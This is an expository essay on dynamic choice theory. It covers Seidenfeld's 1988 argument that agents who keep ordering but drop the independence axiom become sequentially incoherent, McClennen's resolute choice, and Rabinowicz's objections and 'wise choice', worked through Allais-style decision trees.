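# Teddy Seidenfeld's critique of resolute choice and Edward McClennen's theory of dynamic choice

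## Choosing in decision trees without the independence axiom, and McClennen's answer

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it assigns each possible outcome a numerical utility, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. The theory rests on a few axioms about preference, and people who want to revise it have mostly challenged either ordering or independence.

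Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that an agent who keeps the ordering axiom but drops independence becomes incoherent when it makes a series of choices. Edward McClennen, a philosopher then at Washington University in St. Louis, thought such an agent could avoid this by sticking to its plans. They debated the question in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* in 1988.

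### The two axioms

Ordering is the axiom that preferences rank all options completely and transitively, and that the ranking stays the same whichever set of options is available. McClennen's chapter *Introduction and sketch of the main argument* (1990) treats this sameness across sets as a distinct condition that theorists usually leave implicit. For example, a diner who ranks chicken above beef should not reverse the two on learning that fish is also available.

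The independence axiom concerns lotteries, where XpZ is a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z. Under the axiom, an agent prefers XpZ to YpZ exactly when it prefers X to Y, for any Z and any p above zero. The rationale is that only one outcome of a lottery happens, so Z should not affect how X compares with Y. X and Y may themselves be lotteries. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, observes that the axiom would be far less controversial, and far weaker, if it covered only simple outcomes.

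The most famous violation comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Let X be $1 million for certain, Y a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and Z nothing. Many people prefer X to Y. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, since the odds are nearly equal and the prize is five times bigger.

When p is 0.11, XpZ is an 11% chance of $1 million, and YpZ is a 10% chance of $5 million, because 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. The agent prefers X to Y but YpZ to XpZ, which violates independence. No choice of utilities can account for both preferences. If "nothing" has a utility of zero, preferring X to Y means that u($1M) > 10/11 × u($5M). Multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives 0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M), which is the opposite of the agent's second preference.

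### Three ways through one tree

If the agent makes only one choice between lotteries, it gets the lottery it prefers and comes to no harm. The trouble arises only in a decision tree, a diagram of a problem with several steps, where the agent chooses the branch at choice nodes and chance determines it at chance nodes.

At the start of this tree, which Rabinowicz adapts from McClennen, the agent picks one of two branches. On the open branch, a chance event occurs with probability 0.11. If it occurs, the agent chooses between X and Y. If it doesn't, the agent gets Z. The other branch leaves no later choice, so the agent has three possible plans in all. That branch depends on the same event and gives the agent X plus $10 if the event occurs and Z plus $10 if it doesn't.

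| Plan | Event occurs (0.11) | Event fails (0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| X plan: open branch, then X | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Y plan: open branch, then Y | 10/11 chance of $5,000,000 | $0 |
| Bonus plan: rival branch | $1,000,010 | $10 |

At the start, the agent likes the Y plan best, which gives a 10% chance of $5 million. The bonus plan ranks second, because $10 is too little to change the agent's preference between the big prizes. The X plan ranks last.

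A *myopic* chooser starts on the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will carry it out, so it starts on the Y plan. If the event fails, as it usually does, the chooser gets Z, which is nothing. If the event occurs, the chooser reaches the second choice node, where it prefers X to Y, so it drops the plan and takes X, the million. The rival branch would have given it the same outcomes without the $10 loss, so the chooser ends up $10 poorer than it had to be whether or not the event occurs.

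The agent's tastes did not change. It preferred X to Y at the start and still does at the second node. Its mistake was to treat the tree as equivalent to its normal form, which recasts the problem as a single choice among complete plans, made at the start. The agent would lose nothing if it could pick the Y plan and leave a robot to execute it, but in the tree it has to choose again.

A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its later choices by reasoning back from the end of the tree. At the second node it would take X, so the Y plan is not feasible because the agent cannot expect to complete it. Of the two remaining plans, the bonus plan is $10 better than the X plan. The sophisticated chooser therefore takes the rival branch and avoids the sure loss, though it initially ranked the Y plan higher.

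A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out, even where it would choose differently without a plan. It takes the open branch and, if the event occurs, takes Y. This plan gives it a 10% chance of $5 million.

The economist Robert Strotz had already distinguished the first two ways of choosing in 1956, for consumers whose tastes change over time, as the economist Gianna Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. McClennen added the resolute chooser. He used a tree of the same shape with smaller sums. It offers $2,400 for certain against a 33/34 chance of $2,500, with a rival branch that pays one dollar extra.

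Defenders of independence have argued from the sure loss that preferences must be irrational if they lead an agent to a worse result by its own standards. McClennen replies in *A critique of the pragmatic arguments* (1990) that such pragmatic arguments beg the question by assuming a myopic agent. He is plainly right about the tree with the $10 bonus, because the sophisticated and resolute choosers have the same Allais preferences and avoid the loss.

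### Paying to lose an option

McClennen still had to explain why anyone should be resolute when foresight is enough to prevent the loss. His answer uses a second tree.

The open branch stays as it was, but the rival branch now costs $10 and binds the agent to Y. On the rival branch, the agent gets Y if the event occurs, with no option to switch to X, and gets Z if the event does not occur. The agent pays the $10 in either case.

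The sophisticated chooser expects to take X at the second node of the open branch, so it values that branch as an 11% chance of $1 million. It prefers the binding branch's 10% chance of $5 million, even after the $10 charge, so it pays $10 to remove the option of taking X. Yet it could have declined X and followed the Y plan on the open branch, which would have given it the same prizes in the same circumstances for free.

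For McClennen this is a defect, because he judges principles of choice by how well they serve the agent's ends. According to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen counts a principle as an axiom of rational choice only if an agent who violates it pursues its objectives less effectively than it could have in the same circumstances. A resolute chooser with the same initial ranking takes the open branch, sticks with Y, and keeps its $10, so it does better than the sophisticated chooser in every possible case.

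Rabinowicz spells out the sophisticated chooser's answer. The free plan does beat the one the agent paid for, whatever happens, but it was never feasible, because an agent who started on it would have taken X. The agent has not failed by doing worse than a plan it could not have completed, and has no reason to regret passing that plan up. The sophisticated chooser also defends paying to lose an option, calling it a prejudice to think that extra options can never hurt a rational agent. Odysseus, for example, had good reason to have his crew tie him to the mast.

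This answer is consistent, but the free plan is infeasible only because the agent expects to prefer X at the second node and is assumed to act on that preference. Nothing in the tree prevents the agent from taking Y there. McClennen rejects the assumption that the agent will act on its preference for X. Both sides agree that an agent should choose among feasible plans, but they disagree about whether adopting a plan can help to make it feasible.

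### Giving up separability

McClennen had been questioning independence since "Sure-Thing Doubts", a paper of 1983 whose title refers to the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the axiom. The full theory came seven years later, when McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, set out a framework for choice over time. His main target was the economist Peter Hammond's argument that consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of acts matter, requires both ordering and independence. McClennen split the argument into separate conditions, to find out which of them a violator of independence should reject. Three of them do the work here:

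- *Dynamic consistency*: at later nodes the agent chooses as its adopted plan prescribes.
- *Normal-form coincidence*: the agent accepts the same plans whether it must carry them out step by step or can fix everything with one choice at the start.
- *Separability*: at each node the agent judges the rest of the tree as if it stood alone.

Separability, dynamic consistency and normal-form coincidence together imply independence if we also assume that an agent choosing once and for all ranks plans by the lotteries they produce. If the agent prefers X to Y when it considers the open branch by itself, then by separability it will choose X if the event occurs. By dynamic consistency, it must then adopt the X plan at the start. By normal-form coincidence, it would also pick the X plan in a single choice at the start. That choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million,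 so the agent must prefer the 11% chance.

An agent with Allais preferences does not prefer the 11% chance, so it must break one of the conditions. The myopic chooser breaks dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser breaks normal-form coincidence, since it would pick the Y plan in a single choice but won't start on it in the tree. The resolute chooser breaks separability. McClennen concedes in his chapter *Conclusions* (1990) that the derivation gives the axioms little support by itself, because anyone who finds violations of the axioms plausible can use the same derivation to reject one of the conditions. He grants that people who want to keep separability can do this too, by narrowing the set of feasible plans as the sophisticated chooser does.

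A thought experiment that Lotito takes from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa shows why separability has strong intuitive appeal. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you win some prize Q. If you draw a white one, you choose between X and Y. Suppose you draw a white ball. Should your choice depend on what Q would have been? Raiffa's argument for independence works only if the answer is no, but a resolute agent with the usual Allais preferences has to answer yes. In Allais's original problem, people also prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. So the resolute agent takes X if Q was $1 million and Y if Q was nothing, even though Q is no longer possible in either case.

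McClennen accepts this because, by his pragmatic test, it does the agent no harm. The resolute agent gets the plan it ranked highest without using resources to bind itself, so McClennen sees no reason to call separability a requirement of rationality. The weak point is that he judges harm from the start of the tree. At the second node the agent passes up X for Y, and someone who accepts separability will count that as a loss.

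McClennen had a partial reply. He treats the agent as a series of selves, one for each time, and holds that resolve is realistic when its absence would leave both the earlier and the later self worse off. The tree with the binding fee meets this condition, because without resolve the agent pays $10 and every later self is $10 poorer. The tree with the bonus does not, because only the earlier self gains from resolve. With resolve, the self who reaches the second node gets Y, but it prefers the $1,000,010 that foresight would have left it.

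McClennen's answer rests on a view he shares with the philosopher David Gauthier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that, for both, a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves its concerns, even when this leads to an act that does not serve them best. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle challenges this view. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day, and the money arrives before you have to drink. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that you should drink because you did well to adopt the plan, which many readers find absurd.

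### Commitment or changed preference

"Resolve" can mean two things here. It may be an inner commitment, in which case the agent still prefers X at the second node but takes Y because it had decided to. Or the agent's preferences may respond to the plan, so that once it has adopted the Y plan and the event has occurred, it prefers Y.

McClennen's text can be read as saying either that a resolute agent's later preferences change to fit the plan or that the agent acts against them. Lotito quotes him as making the initial evaluation "dispositive of evaluation in the future", which suggests the first reading, but she also describes a resolute agent who intentionally chooses what it disprefers. Rabinowicz takes the first reading and describes resolve as a readiness to adapt one's preferences to the chosen plan.

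If we read the agent as having an inner commitment, it acts against its current preference and needs a reason to do so. If we read its preferences as having adapted, it now wants to take Y and faces no such conflict, but we still have to explain why its preferences should change.

The economist Mark Machina answers that question with a model in which the agent at the second node still counts the 89% risk of nothing that it has already run. The agent compares the two whole lotteries, as it did at the start, and again prefers the one with Y. Lotito regards this model as substantially equivalent to McClennen's, but the two can differ when an agent reaches the second node without having made a plan. A resolute chooser in the first sense then has no commitment to keep and may take X, while Machina's agent still takes Y because it has run the same risk.

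### The standard money pump

A better-known pragmatic argument concerns ordering and uses a money pump, a sequence of choices in which the agent gives up, for no gain, something it could have kept for free. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap a computer for one he prefers. He starts with C and $100. He pays to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and ends with C and $97.

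Alex can avoid this by looking ahead, provided that the offers end once he refuses one. He can see that if he holds A, he will pay to swap it for C. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up with C and $97, while refusing it leaves him with B and $99. He prefers B to C, so he will refuse. Knowing that he will keep B, he accepts the first offer and pays one dollar for a computer he prefers.

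McClennen conceded that the sophisticated chooser "manages to avoid being pumped", as Rabinowicz quotes him in *Money Pump with Foresight*. This concession covers only the standard pump, and Rabinowicz later found a modified one that works against agents with foresight. But it means that avoiding the standard pump is no argument for resolute over sophisticated choice. For that argument, McClennen needs trees like the one with the binding fee, where foresight keeps the agent consistent but still costs it $10.

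## The 1988 exchange: should ordering or independence go?

By 1988 many theorists had dealt with Allais's problem by dropping independence. *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (Seidenfeld 1988) opens with a list of them, including Machina, McClennen, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. But dropping ordering can also allow the Allais choices, so Seidenfeld asked what difference it makes which axiom is dropped.

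Seidenfeld answered that the difference appears in decision trees. An agent that keeps ordering and drops independence falls into what he calls *sequential incoherence*, meaning that its choices change when an outcome at a later choice node is replaced by one it values equally. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, had proposed a theory that drops ordering, and Seidenfeld argued that Levi's agents avoid the incoherence. He defended only Levi's proposal, not every theory without ordering, as the journal's *Editors' Note* on the exchange makes clear.

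### The result and its assumptions

The proof, on pages 281 to 283 of the article, concerns a sophisticated chooser. Besides ordering, the proof makes three assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- *Stochastic dominance*: the agent prefers a lottery that improves its chances of winning larger sums and worsens none of them.
- *An Archimedean condition*: no lottery is infinitely better or worse than another. Seidenfeld uses a form in which every lottery has a cash equivalent, a sure sum that the agent values exactly as much.
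- *Reduction of compound lotteries*: only the overall chances matter. For example, an 11% chance of a 10/11 chance of $5 million counts as a 10% chance of $5 million.

If such an agent violates independence, then some decision tree makes it sequentially incoherent.

If replacing a lottery X with its cash equivalent c(X) never changed the value of a larger lottery containing X, then XpZ would be as good as c(X)pZ, and YpZ as good as c(Y)pZ. The two cash versions differ only in one prize, so by stochastic dominance the agent would prefer the one with the bigger prize. Since c(X) is bigger than c(Y) exactly when the agent prefers X to Y, the agent would prefer XpZ to YpZ exactly when it prefers X to Y, which is the independence axiom.

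So an agent who violates independence must value some larger lottery differently once cash replaces part of it. The tree includes a rival option whose value lies between the lottery's values before and after the replacement. The replacement then changes which branch the agent takes.

### A swap that reverses the first move

Rabinowicz illustrates the problem with a variant of Seidenfeld's tree that uses the lotteries from Allais's problem. The agent first goes up or down, and then a chance event occurs with probability 0.11. If the event occurs after the agent went up, the agent chooses between X, the sure $1 million, and Y, the 10/11 chance of $5 million. If it occurs after the agent went down, the agent chooses between Y and nothing. If the event does not occur, the agent wins nothing on either branch. Going down costs a small sum, say $10, whatever happens.

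| Plan | Event occurs (0.11) | Event fails (0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then X | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Up, then Y | 10/11 chance of $5,000,000 | $0 |
| Down, then Y | 10/11 chance of $5,000,000, less $10 | −$10 |
| Down, then nothing | −$10 | −$10 |

A sophisticated chooser with Allais preferences would take X on the upper branch, so going up and then taking Y is not a feasible plan. On the lower branch it would take Y, because the alternative there is to get nothing. It therefore chooses between going up for an 11% chance of $1 million and going down for a 10% chance of $5 million, less $10. It prefers the latter, so it goes down.

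We now replace Y on the lower branch with its cash equivalent, which must be less than $1 million because the agent prefers $1 million to Y. Rabinowicz suggests $600,000 or $700,000, so we use $650,000. Going down now gives an 11% chance of $650,000, less the same $10 charge. Going up still gives an 11% chance of $1 million, so the agent goes up.

This violates *dynamic substitution*, the principle that a plan stays admissible when a choice within it is replaced by another and the agent is indifferent between the two. A plan is admissible if the agent's decision rule permits it, given the options available. Going down stops being admissible after the swap.

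Seidenfeld treats dynamic substitution as a condition of coherence. The agent knows from the start that it will be indifferent between Y and $650,000 at the lower node. Yet swapping one for the other reverses its first move, even though its tastes don't change along the way and the rest of the tree stays the same.

### Why Seidenfeld blames independence

The sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, reasoning back from the end of the tree, and has preferences that violate independence. Seidenfeld blames the preferences. If the chooser obeyed independence and valued Y and $650,000 equally, it would also value an 11% chance of one as much as an 11% chance of the other. The swap would then leave the value of the lower branch unchanged, and the chooser, still using backward induction, would make the same first move as before.

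The example alone doesn't establish this verdict, because the reversal also disappears if we keep the Allais preferences and drop backward induction. A myopic chooser and a resolute chooser both go up intending to take Y, whether or not anyone makes the swap. Seidenfeld has shown that, given his other assumptions, backward induction and a violation of independence together produce the reversal. To blame the violation of independence, he also needs a reason to keep backward induction.

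Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, call Seidenfeld's result important but note that it needs a strong form of backward induction, in which agents expect to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Rabinowicz grants that backward induction is controversial for this sort of reason. He sets the problem aside here because he thinks it arises only in trees with longer branches, where an agent may have to trust its own rationality after making a series of moves that backward induction rules out.

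### The complaint about regret

Another complaint can be made using the same tree, and it is easy to confuse with the charge of incoherence. In the tree before the swap, the sophisticated chooser goes down. If the event fails, the agent has lost $10 it would have kept by going up. If the event occurs, it can have Y minus $10 or just lose $10, whereas going up would have let it choose X or Y without paying. Either way, the agent will wish it had gone up, and it knows this before it moves.

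McClennen replied in his 1990 book that this regret need not last. Suppose the event occurs and the agent takes Y and wins $5 million. The agent has no reason to wish it had gone up, because it knows it would then have settled for $1 million.

The reply is correct, but it covers only the 10% of cases in which the agent wins. In the other 90%, the agent ends up with less than it would have by going up. A probable loss is not in itself an objection, since anyone who gambles on a small chance of a large prize will probably lose. But it is odd that the agent is certain to regret its move once it learns whether the event has occurred. An expected utility maximizer never faces this certain regret, because if going up is better whether or not the event occurs, it is also better at the start.

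Rabinowicz finds the certain regret embarrassing for the sophisticated chooser, though perhaps tolerable. He also stresses that Seidenfeld's criticism does not depend on it. The charge of incoherence concerns how the agent's choices in two trees relate to each other, and it would apply even if the agent never regretted anything or lost money. This is why Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, considers the argument relevant to people who deny that sure losses matter.

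### How Levi's theory escapes

In Levi's theory, an agent who can't settle on a single probability for each event has a set of probability functions. An option is *E-admissible* if it maximizes expected utility for at least one function in the set, and Levi's rule permits only E-admissible options.

For example, suppose an urn contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion, like the kind Elga and Gustafsson borrow from Daniel Ellsberg. One ticket pays $100 if you draw red, and another pays $100 if you draw black. Suppose also that the agent's probabilities for red run from 0.3 to 0.7, and its utility is the number of dollars. Depending on the probability, the red ticket is worth anything from $30 to $70. So is the black ticket, but it is worth most when the red ticket is worth least.

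If the agent is choosing between the red ticket and a sure $45, Levi's rule permits either, since each is best for some probability in the set. For the same reason, it permits either when the choice is between the black ticket and the $45. But if all three are available, the rule forbids the $45, because at every probability one of the tickets is worth at least $50.

No ranking could produce these verdicts. If the $45 ranked at least as high as each ticket, it would still be a best option when both tickets were available. So Levi's theory gives up ordering, in particular the requirement that one ranking apply to every set of options.

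Another agent has the same set of probabilities but ranks options by their lowest expected value. This agent keeps ordering and violates independence. It values each ticket at $30. It must choose between a sure $40 and the toss of a fair coin. On heads it can take the red ticket or nothing, and on tails the black ticket or nothing. The toss is worth $50 at every probability in the set, so the agent prefers it to the $40.

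The next step replaces the red ticket with $30, which the agent values equally. If the probability of red is 0.7, the black ticket is also worth $30, so the lowest expected value of the toss drops to $30. The agent now takes the $40, showing the same incoherence as in Rabinowicz's tree.

Levi's agent avoids this because no sure sum is equivalent to the red ticket. A sum of $30 matches the ticket only if the probability of red is 0.3, and $50 only if it is 0.5. The agent treats two options as equivalent only if they have the same expected utility under every function in the set. Replacing one such option with another leaves each plan's expected utility unchanged under every function, so the same plans stay E-admissible and dynamic substitution holds even though ordering fails.

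In Allais's problem the probabilities are known, so a set of probability functions doesn't help. Levi therefore lets the agent's utilities be unsettled too, and permits an option if it is best under some combination of probabilities and utilities. Suppose u($1M) is more than 10/11 of u($5M) under some of the agent's utility functions and less under others. Levi's rule then permits both options in each of Allais's choices, so the usual pair of choices is permissible. The swap to $650,000 no longer exchanges things of equal value, because Y's cash equivalent is above $1 million under some utility functions and below it under others.

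The escape depends on this strict notion of equality. Suppose we called two options equal whenever Levi's rule permits either in a choice between only those two. The red ticket and the sure $45 would then be equal. But in a choice between the red ticket and the red ticket plus $1, the rule forbids the plain red ticket. If we replace the plain red ticket with the $45, the rule permits the $45, so dynamic substitution fails.

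Seidenfeld's comparison is also somewhat uneven. An agent who meets his assumptions has a cash equivalent for every lottery, so we can always test the agent with the swap. Levi's agent has far fewer equivalents, and passes partly because the test applies less often.

### Does dynamic substitution beg the question?

In *Ordering and Independence*, McClennen (1988) asked why anyone who rejects independence should accept dynamic substitution. He did not defend the sophisticated chooser by denying that it violates this principle.

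Rabinowicz explains the objection by comparing Seidenfeld's principle about choice nodes with the usual substitution principle, which concerns chance nodes. Under the usual principle, replacing one of a plan's possible chance outcomes with an equally valued one leaves the plan admissible. An agent with Allais preferences rejects this. It values Y and $650,000 equally, but it prefers an 11% chance of Y to an 11% chance of $650,000. If swapping equally valued outcomes can matter at chance nodes, McClennen argued, the agent has no reason to think it can't matter at choice nodes. By relying on his principle, Seidenfeld would then be assuming much of what he set out to prove.

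The tree supports McClennen. The swap reverses the first move only because the agent must pass a chance node before reaching the choice node. If the event were certain to occur, going down would lead to Y less $10 before the swap and $650,000 less $10 after it, while going up would lead to $1 million, so the agent would go up in both cases. The reversal appears when the event has a probability of 0.11, because the agent then compares 11% chances of Y, of $650,000 and of $1 million. Its preferences among these gambles show the same pattern that led it to violate independence in a single choice.

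Still, someone could reject substitution at chance nodes and have a separate reason to accept it at choice nodes. At a choice node the agent settles what happens next, and the sophisticated chooser predicts that choice by looking only at what lies ahead. Seidenfeld needed to turn this difference into an argument, and in a rejoinder to his critics he tried to do so by proving dynamic substitution from ordering and backward induction (Seidenfeld 1988). Without such a proof, McClennen's objection succeeds, because the example would persuade only people who already find independence plausible.

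In *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), Hammond, the third participant in the exchange, opposed giving up either axiom. He presented his consequentialist argument for both axioms in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), and McClennen criticized it in detail in his 1990 book.

### Which plans are available

As in the tree with the binding fee, the sophisticated chooser pays $10 for prizes it would get for free by going up and taking Y, a plan it considers infeasible. A resolute chooser follows that plan both before and after the swap, because the swap affects only a branch it does not take.

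Seidenfeld directed his charge at agents who reason backward. The resolute chooser's choice stays the same in this one tree, but that does not prove that it satisfies dynamic substitution everywhere. If $650,000 replaced the Y on the upper branch instead, the resolute chooser would choose the lower branch. But McClennen rejects separability, so he can deny that the money would serve the agent as well as Y at that node, because an agent that has adopted the plan to take Y will take it even over X.

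*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes the disagreement in terms of what an agent can do. Critics say that Allais preferences lead an agent to act irrationally in decision trees, for example by paying to bind itself. On the paper's reading, Seidenfeld accepts that the agent will act this way but denies that doing so is irrational, because the agent has no better option. McClennen agrees with the critics that it would be irrational but denies that the agent has to act this way. This reading fits Seidenfeld's argument. If he thinks the sure losses are excusable, he needs another objection to dropping independence, and sequential incoherence gives him one.

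The paper traces the deadlock to the question of what the agent's ends are. If the agent cares about lotteries in their own right, taking X at the upper node serves its ends, since it prefers X to Y there, and we can't show that paying $10 to prevent this is irrational. If the agent cares only about outcomes and values lotteries as a means to them, it is irrational to pay $10 for prizes it could have had for free. But the agent can then also avoid the payment by keeping to its plan, without changing its Allais preferences.

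McClennen holds that an agent's resolve makes the better plan available even if the agent will later prefer to abandon it, but Seidenfeld denies this.

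## Seidenfeld's proof and Rabinowicz's objections, 1988 to 2010

In his rejoinder to McClennen and Hammond, Seidenfeld (1988) tried to derive dynamic substitution from principles that a sophisticated chooser already accepts. If the proof works, any agent who keeps ordering and reasons backward must accept dynamic substitution, even if it rejects independence. A sophisticated chooser would then violate its own principles if its first move changed when a later option was swapped for one it considers equally good.

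### The proof

The proof has three premises:

- *Stability of values*: the agent's preferences among options stay the same as it moves through the tree.
- *Ordering*: the agent's choices from different sets of feasible plans all follow one ranking of plans.
- *Dynamic feasibility*: a plan is feasible only if backward induction permits its later moves.

Take two plans that differ at a single choice node, where one picks option o and the other picks option o′. The agent is indifferent between the two options, and by stability it will still be indifferent when it reaches the node. Now imagine a tree that offers only these two plans and a third that is worse than either. Seidenfeld reasons as follows:

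1. At the later node both o and o′ are admissible. The two plans are otherwise identical, so by dynamic feasibility both are admissible at the start, and the worse plan is not.
2. By ordering, the agent must be indifferent between two plans that are both admissible in the same choice.
3. Ordering makes indifference transitive. We can therefore make further swaps of this kind at other choice nodes, and the agent will value the resulting plan as much as the original.
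4. By ordering again, if two plans rank equally, one is admissible wherever the other would be. So swapping equally valued moves never affects whether a plan is admissible, which is what dynamic substitution says.

Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in 1995, and again in 1997, that the argument goes wrong at step 1.

### A plan that ties later but not now

Rabinowicz's counterexample uses the Allais lotteries. The agent goes up or down. If it goes down, it gets nothing. If it goes up, a chance event has a probability of 0.11 of occurring. If the event occurs, the agent chooses between Y (the 10/11 chance of $5 million) and Y's cash equivalent, which we again take to be $650,000. If the event doesn't occur, the agent gets nothing.

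| Plan | Event occurs (0.11) | Event fails (0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery plan: up, then Y | 10/11 chance of $5,000,000 | $0 |
| Cash plan: up, then the cash | $650,000 | $0 |
| Down | $0 | $0 |

This is the kind of tree Seidenfeld asked us to imagine. The lottery plan and the cash plan differ at one node, where the agent is indifferent between the options, and going down is worse than either plan. By step 1, both plans should be admissible at the start.

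But the agent prefers the lottery plan to the cash plan. The lottery plan gives a 10% chance of $5 million, and the cash plan gives an 11% chance of $650,000. An agent with Allais preferences prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, so it must also prefer that lottery to an 11% chance of $650,000. If it can carry out either plan, only the lottery plan is admissible.

Step 1 infers that both plans are permitted at the start from the fact that both options are permitted at the later node. An agent who obeys independence can safely make this inference, because if it values Y and $650,000 equally, it also values equal chances of them equally. The sophisticated chooser with Allais preferences can't safely make it, so the step seems to need independence, and McClennen's complaint applies again.

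### What to expect of yourself at a tie

The counterexample assumed that the agent can carry out either plan. Backward induction doesn't settle whether the agent can, because it requires the agent to predict that it will make the best move at each later node, and here two moves are equally good. Rabinowicz considers three ways of settling the question.

Suppose the agent keeps to its plan unless it has a positive reason to leave it. Backward induction can then split the tree into two versions, one in which the agent expects to take Y and one in which it expects to take the cash. Going up is the best first move in both versions, so both plans are feasible. The agent compares them and adopts the lottery plan. If the event occurs, it has no reason to switch to the cash, so it takes Y. On this reading step 1 is invalid, since the cash plan is feasible but not admissible. The economist Geir Asheim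 developed a similar treatment of ties. Rabinowicz notes that Seidenfeld seems unwilling to grant that agents keep to their plans in this way.

Suppose instead that the agent picks at random, so that before it reaches the node it must regard Y and the cash as equally likely. Then it can't expect to complete either plan. At the start it can decide only to go up and then, if the event occurs, take one or the other. Step 1 fails again, this time because neither plan is feasible, so neither is admissible.

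Random picking is odd for agents who violate independence, because they can care how a tie is broken. Doody shows this in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* for Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, in which a risk-averse agent gives less weight than usual to its chances of doing better than the worst outcome. For such an agent, tossing a coin to decide is often worse than just taking one of the options.

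For example, suppose an agent's utility equals the number of dollars it receives, and it squares the probability of each improvement. It values a 50% chance of $400 at 0.25 × $400, or $100, so it is indifferent between this gamble and a sure $100. If it tosses a coin to decide between them, it has a 75% chance of at least $100 and a 25% chance of $300 more. It values the toss at 0.5625 × $100 + 0.0625 × $300, or $75. An agent that can't predict its own pick faces the same odds from the start of the tree, even though it tosses no coin. It would do better to choose in advance, if it can.

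Rabinowicz's remaining suggestion is to relax the definition of feasibility, so that a plan is feasible if the agent *might* complete it. Both plans then qualify. But since the agent may well abandon a plan, it would be a mistake to value it by what it yields when completed. Rabinowicz proposes to value it by what the agent can expect after *starting* on it, allowing for the chance of deviating. If the agent is equally likely to take Y or the cash, both plans offer a 5% chance of $5 million, a 5.5% chance of $650,000, and otherwise nothing. The agent is indifferent between them and prefers both to going down, so step 1 holds.

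The problem now shifts to ordering, because what the agent can expect from starting on a plan depends on which other plans are available. To see this, suppose the lower branch instead pays $650,010 if the event occurs and $10 if it doesn't, slightly more than the cash plan would pay if completed.

| Options if the event occurs after going up | What going up offers | First move |
|---|---|---|
| Y or $650,000 | 5% chance of $5,000,000, 5.5% chance of $650,000 | Up |
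| Only Y | 10% chance of $5,000,000 | Up |
| Only $650,000 | 11% chance of $650,000 | Down |

The cash plan is admissible when Y is also available but not when Y is removed, although the lower branch is the same in both cases. No fixed ranking of plans could produce both results. The last two rows also violate dynamic substitution directly, because when only one of the two options is available, it matters which one it is.

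The first row depends on the assumption that the agent prefers the mixture to the 11% chance of $650,000 with the extra $10. Allais preferences alone don't guarantee this, but the assumption is mild because the mixture pays about four times as much on average.

I think Rabinowicz's defense of the sophisticated chooser preserves ordering, the axiom the chooser was supposed to keep. The agent still ranks lotteries in one fixed order, but the lottery it gets by starting on the cash plan varies from tree to tree. Seidenfeld's proof requires a fixed ranking of plans, which a fixed ranking of lotteries no longer provides once an agent may abandon its plans at a tie.

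### Wise choice

Rabinowicz did not conclude that sophisticated choice is the best policy for people who violate independence. A sophisticated chooser with such preferences sometimes pays to lose options and sometimes avoids free information. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) proposed a policy he calls *wise choice*, which combines foresight with a possible adjustment of preferences to the adopted plan.

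As Rabinowicz describes it, a wise chooser predicts, for each plan the tree allows, whether it would carry out that plan after adopting it. It then picks the best plan that it would carry out. A sophisticated chooser also predicts its own later choices, but it assumes that adopting a plan will not change what it prefers later. The wise chooser takes into account how readily it sticks to the plans it adopts.

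In the earlier tree, where the agent can pay $10 to bind itself to Y, a wise chooser's decision depends only on how much self-control it has. If it knows that it tends to keep to its decisions, adopting the plan of taking Y will make it prefer Y when the time comes, so the plan is feasible and it keeps its $10. If it knows that it would drop the plan when it could take a sure million, the free plan isn't feasible, and it pays the $10. It acts like a resolute chooser in the first case and a sophisticated chooser in the second, but it follows the same policy in both.

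Wise choice therefore requires neither separability nor normal-form coincidence. The agent that keeps its $10 violates separability, as a resolute chooser does, and the agent that pays violates normal-form coincidence, as a sophisticated chooser does.

McClennen would say that the agent who pays is less rational. Rabinowicz denies this. In his view, the ability to bind one's later choices is useful, varies between people, usually weakens over longer periods and improves with training, but whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when making it. An agent that can't control its later choices should take that into account, like any other fact about its situation.

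Rabinowicz compares the agent to a married couple with shared assets. The wife ranks y above x and x above z, while the husband ranks z above y. The wife would pay a trader to swap x for y, the husband would pay to swap y for z, and the wife would pay to swap z for x. The couple would then have x again but less money, although neither spouse has cyclical preferences or made an irrational trade. He thinks that an agent's decisions at different times can likewise conflict without any of them being irrational.

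How persuasive this is depends on whether one accepts that a person at two times resembles two people. McClennen cannot easily reject the comparison outright, since he too describes an agent as a series of selves. He could still insist that these selves have more reason to cooperate than spouses do. But Rabinowicz can grant that cooperation would be better for the agent and deny only that each self is irrational when they fail to cooperate.

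Seidenfeld's proof assumes that a chooser's values are stable. If it works at all, it therefore applies to choosers whose preferences stay the same, but not to wise choosers whose preferences adapt to their plans.

### The exchange of 2000

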